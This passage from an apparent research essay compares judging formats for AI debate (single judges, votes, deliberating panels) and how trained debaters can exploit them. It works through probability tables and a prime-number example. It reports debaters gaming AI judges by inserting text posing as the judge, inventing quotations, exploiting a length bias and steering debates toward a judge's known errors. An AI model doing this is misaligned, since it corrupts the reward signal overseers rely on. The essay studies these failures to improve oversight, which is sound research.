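The most important comparison missing from the experiment is a majority vote by mixed panels without discussion. If seven judges who are each right 58.3% of the time made independent errors, their majority would be right about 68% of the time. The judges' assigned beliefs make their errors far from independent, so the real figure could be much lower, and it might be above or below the 64.3% that individual judges reached through discussion. The experiment therefore shows that discussion helps the members of a mixed panel, but not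 that a developer should choose discussion over a vote.

The nearest evidence comes from tasks without debaters. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) formed groups of three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone, then the three exchanged very short messages for up to ten rounds, stopping once they agreed on an answer. Barrera-Lemarchand also worked on the experiment with AI debates.

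In one study, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from photographs. The groups' agreed answers had about 16% less squared error, on a logarithmic scale, than the average of the same three models' first estimates. Letting the models see each other's estimates without discussing them also helped, but less. In another study, the models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, which had accepted half of them for talks and rejected the other half. The agreed rating again predicted the decision better than the average of the first ratings. Groups made up of copies of one model did not benefit from discussion.

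This result fits the pattern in the AI debates, and the study includes the comparison with pooled first answers that Carro and colleagues did not make. It also suggests that requiring agreement may do less harm in a mixed group, since these groups had to agree and still improved. Carro and colleagues required consensus only from copies of one model. But Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues averaged estimates and ratings, whose errors can offset each other in a way that errors in votes for one of two answers cannot. Their models also faced no skilled opponent trying to mislead all three at once.

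Carro and colleagues could fill much of the gap without running new debates. Every judge in their mixed panels gave an answer after the debate and before the discussion, just as the people did. They could count those answers as votes, then count the final answers the same way, to compare the accuracy of an independent vote with that of a vote after discussion. The judges, debates and scoring would be the same for both.

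## Debaters trained to win against each kind of judge

The debaters in the experiment by Carro and colleagues never learned whether they had won. A judging format that does well against such debaters can do badly against debaters trained to win, because training reinforces the lies that persuade the judges.

### The most persuasive wrong answer

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. In their model, both debaters know the truth, and each picks an answer and argues for it as well as possible. A debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. If answers can only be right or wrong, the error is 0 or 1.

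They define two standards. A design promotes truth in expectation, to within ε, if the average error under best play is at most ε. It promotes truth in the worst case if the error never exceeds ε, whatever the facts are and whichever of their optimal strategies the debaters use. If answers are either right or wrong and ε is 0.05, a design meets the first standard even if the wrong answer wins one debate in twenty under best play, but it meets the second only if the wrong answer never wins.

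Probably no human judge could meet the second standard, but a developer can still ask how often the best available lie wins, as well as how often an average one does. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, raise a similar concern about AI systems that do research. If developers train these systems for human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

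### One lie against each format

Suppose a wrong argument fools each judge with the same probability, independently of the others. The table gives its chance of winning the verdict.

| Judging format | Lie that fools each judge 30% of the time | Lie that fools each judge 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| Majority of nine | 9.9% | 73.3% |
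| Panel of three, one unfooled member convinces the rest | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| Panel of three, one fooled member convinces the rest | 65.7% | 93.6% |

A majority vote protects against the first lie but makes the second more likely to succeed. A deliberating panel reaches the same verdict as a vote if the initial majority always prevails. It does better than a vote if members who see the flaw can demonstrate it to the others, as in "truth wins" tasks, and worse if the lie is easier to pass on than its refutation.

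An experiment with untrained debaters could easily favour the wrong format. Suppose a debater has 100 arguments for false answers, of which 99 fool each judge 30% of the time and one fools each judge 60% of the time. If the debater picks at random, its arguments fool a single judge 30.3% of the time and a majority of three 22.0%, so voting looks better. After training, the debater uses only the strongest argument, which fools the single judge 60% of the time and the majority 64.8%.

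Voting may still delay a debater's discovery of a good lie. Suppose a clumsy early version fools each judge 10% of the time. It wins about 1,000 of 10,000 debates before a single judge, but only about 9 when nine independent judges decide by majority vote. A debater that hardly ever wins with the clumsy version has little chance to improve it. This protection disappears if the developer rewards debaters by their share of the votes, since even the clumsy lie then gets some reward.

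Training against a deliberating panel would also reward arguments that fooled judges can repeat to their colleagues, and arguments that prepare them to resist a correction. In the hospital debate, South's debater already says that anyone can split up figures until the loser looks like the winner. If Ruth and Omar remember this when Ines starts to split up the figures, they may take her explanation for a trick. The experiments on group reasoning could not have revealed this risk, because nobody in them had designed the wrong answer to survive a discussion.

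### Steering a debate to the judge's mistake

A debater can also choose what the judge has to decide. Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI model this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). They assume the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

The debate about prime numbers shows how little this assumption guarantees. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and Alice claims there are 78,499. Suppose the judge is wrong about only one of those million numbers, 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. At every split, Alice adds the extra prime to the half that contains 91. Bob correctly points to that half each time, until the judge has to decide whether 91 is prime. The judge says it is, so Alice can win with this lie every time.

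Hilton and Irving propose a fix that gives Bob more power. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions, and he may change the judge's answer to any marked question. In the example, Bob marks the question of whether 91 is prime and changes the judge's answer to "not prime", so Alice's lie fails.

The drawback is that some true claims fail too. If Alice gives the correct total, Bob can mark 97, which is prime, and declare that it isn't. With an ε of 1%, Bob can change the answers for 10,000 numbers, so Alice can't defend any exact count. She can still defend the claim that there are fewer than 100,000 primes below one million, because 10,000 false additions would only raise the count to 88,498. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives errors on any ε share of the questions.

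Bob could not write a rule covering every possible question, so Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question separately. The developer would check on a random sample of questions that the copy does not mark too many.

A harder problem is deciding which questions the share refers to. A judge might be wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask but on most of the questions trained debaters steer towards. A developer can find the second kind in the debaters' transcripts, but still needs to know the right answers. A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε without them. One suggestion in reply was to give the questions to teams with more expertise and time. Another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little, which sets ε by what is practical for the developer rather than by what is safe.

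### The case for juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a theoretical argument for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests that diverse juries could reduce this risk.

The prime-number debate shows how much a jury might help. Suppose each judge is wrong about 1% of the numbers below one million, and the judges' mistakes are unrelated. Alice can beat a single judge with any of about 10,000 numbers. To beat a majority vote of three judges, she needs a number that at least two get wrong, and there are about 298 of those. With nine judges, she needs a number that at least five get wrong, and the chance that one exists is about 1%. Voting protects much better here than the earlier calculations suggested, because most judges are right about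 almost every number.

But most judges who find 91 hard do so because it is odd and isn't a multiple of 3 or 5. If every member of the jury thinks 91 is prime, Alice needs only that number, and a larger jury doesn't help. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also warn about such shared biases. They leave open how to calibrate jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether it should deliberate, and whether it should mix people with AI models. They consider it crucial to measure how judges do on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards.

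### Judges that the debater can study

The danger grows if the same judges decide every debate. Suppose a debater tries different rhetorical tactics. Each tactic has a 30% chance of working on a given judge, and if it works once, it works on that judge every time. The table gives the chance that the debater finds at least one tactic that wins reliably.

| Tactics tried | One fixed judge | Majority of three fixed judges | Three fixed judges, one unfooled member convinces the rest |
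|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 91.2% | 23.9% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 93.5% |

Using a fixed panel mostly delays the debater from learning to fool the judges. Drawing new judges from a large pool for each debate works better in this example, because no tactic fools more than about 30% of the pool. Human judges normally change anyway, but a developer who uses AI judges would have to rotate different models deliberately, and would gain little if the models share the same weaknesses.

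Experiments that train a single AI system against AI judges, without an opponent, suggest that a system trained to persuade one judge often becomes more persuasive to others, even when it is wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model to give answers to school mathematics problems that the same model, acting as judge, would accept. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%, while the model's accuracy stayed near 20%. Models from two other companies also accepted more of the wrong answers after the training, although they had not been used as judges in it.

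Zhou then counted an answer as accepted only if all three models accepted it. This rule still let through 55% of the wrong answers. If the three had erred independently at the rates Zhou measured, it would have let through about 47%. Most of the failure therefore came from each judge's own error rate, and only a small part from their tendency to be wrong together. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. A larger model that had no part in the reward also accepted wrong answers more often.

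Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before assessing the proposed one worked far better. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the instructions only told it to work out the answer for itself. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can be fooled only if it makes the same mistake. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems alone, whereas developers want debate for questions that the judge cannot answer. In a programming test, writing down an answer first made the weakest judge slightly worse.

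A stronger judge can also accept fewer wrong answers from models trained against it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small models against judges of different sizes. One judge accepted 27% of wrong answers before training and 86% late in training. A larger judge from the same family went from 16% to 47%. A majority vote of three independent judges as good as the larger one would have accepted about 46%, almost as many as one such judge alone.

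Training against a judge does not expose all of its weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward signals, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. The models they trained began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. The models took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task. A test that ends after a few hundred steps can therefore make a judge look safer than it is.

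### Debate training against one AI judge

These experiments had no opponent to point out the errors. Kenton and colleagues measured the effect of adding one, using mathematics problems. Their judge stayed the same throughout training. In some runs it saw only Alice's solution, and in others it also saw Bob's critique.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the accuracy of her solutions peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert text written as if it came from the judge or Bob. Such text appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

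With Bob, the judge continued to tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training signal | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers, no judge | 77.3% |

The absence of a later decline in accuracy matters more than the gain of about two percentage points at the peak, because on questions without known answers, a developer would not know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

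Even in the runs without Bob, the judge voted eight times on every solution, but Alice still learned to fool it because repeated votes cancel only random errors. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong training against any fixed source of reward will teach a model to find and exploit that source's flaws unless something in the process prevents this, as Bob did in their experiment.

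Bob could exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they could keep Bob from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues also report that trained critics learned to exploit the judge in a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026).

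When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, Bob began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply to Bob restored her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge, although she also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

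A panel might be good at catching invented quotations, because any member can check them against the transcript, but someone still has to do so. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate between untrained models helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's view as a claim to check.

Kenton and colleagues used one judge model throughout, so their results don't show whether a vote or a panel would have resisted Alice and Bob for longer. But they show that a trained debater's honesty depends on what wins. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, Alice did so at first but soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, because correct solutions won more often.

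### Three votes on one debate, or one vote on each of three

On a fixed budget, using more judges per debate means running fewer debates. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied the more general question of when it is worth paying for several labels on the same training example.

As before, suppose reading a debate takes ten minutes and discussing it takes another ten. Then 3,000 person-minutes is enough for 300 debates with one judge each, 100 with three independent voters each, or 50 with a panel of three each. The table assumes that "truth wins" on the panel.

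| Judges' errors | One vote on each of 300 debates | Three votes on each of 100 debates | Panel of three on each of 50 debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, each judge right 70% of the time | 210 right, 90 wrong | 78 right, 22 wrong | 49 right, 1 wrong |
| Fully shared, each judge right 70% of the time | 210 right, 90 wrong | 70 right, 30 wrong | 35 right, 15 wrong |
| Misleading debates, each judge right 35% of the time | 105 right, 195 wrong | 28 right, 72 wrong | 36 right, 14 wrong |

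If errors are random, it is usually better to buy one vote on each of three debates than three votes on one debate. Training averages over many debates, and tripling their number improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Taking the majority of three votes widens the margin between right and wrong verdicts in each debate, here from 40 percentage points to 57, but never by a factor of more than 1.5.

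Three votes make more sense if debates are expensive to produce, suitable questions are scarce, or a wrong reward does much more harm than a right one does good. In the first row, 30% of single verdicts are wrong, compared with 22% of majority verdicts.

If the judges all make the same errors, the second and third votes add nothing. Carro and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their AI panels, that the cost of going from three judges to seven was hard to justify.

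In the misleading debates, both voting plans reward the lie more often than the truth. Collecting more verdicts of either kind would only train debaters to lie more consistently. The panel is the only plan of the three that rewards the truth more often, because the table was calculated as if one judge who sees the flaw always persuades the others. If the initial majority always prevailed instead, the panel would reward the truth in 14 of its 50 debates and the lie in 36.
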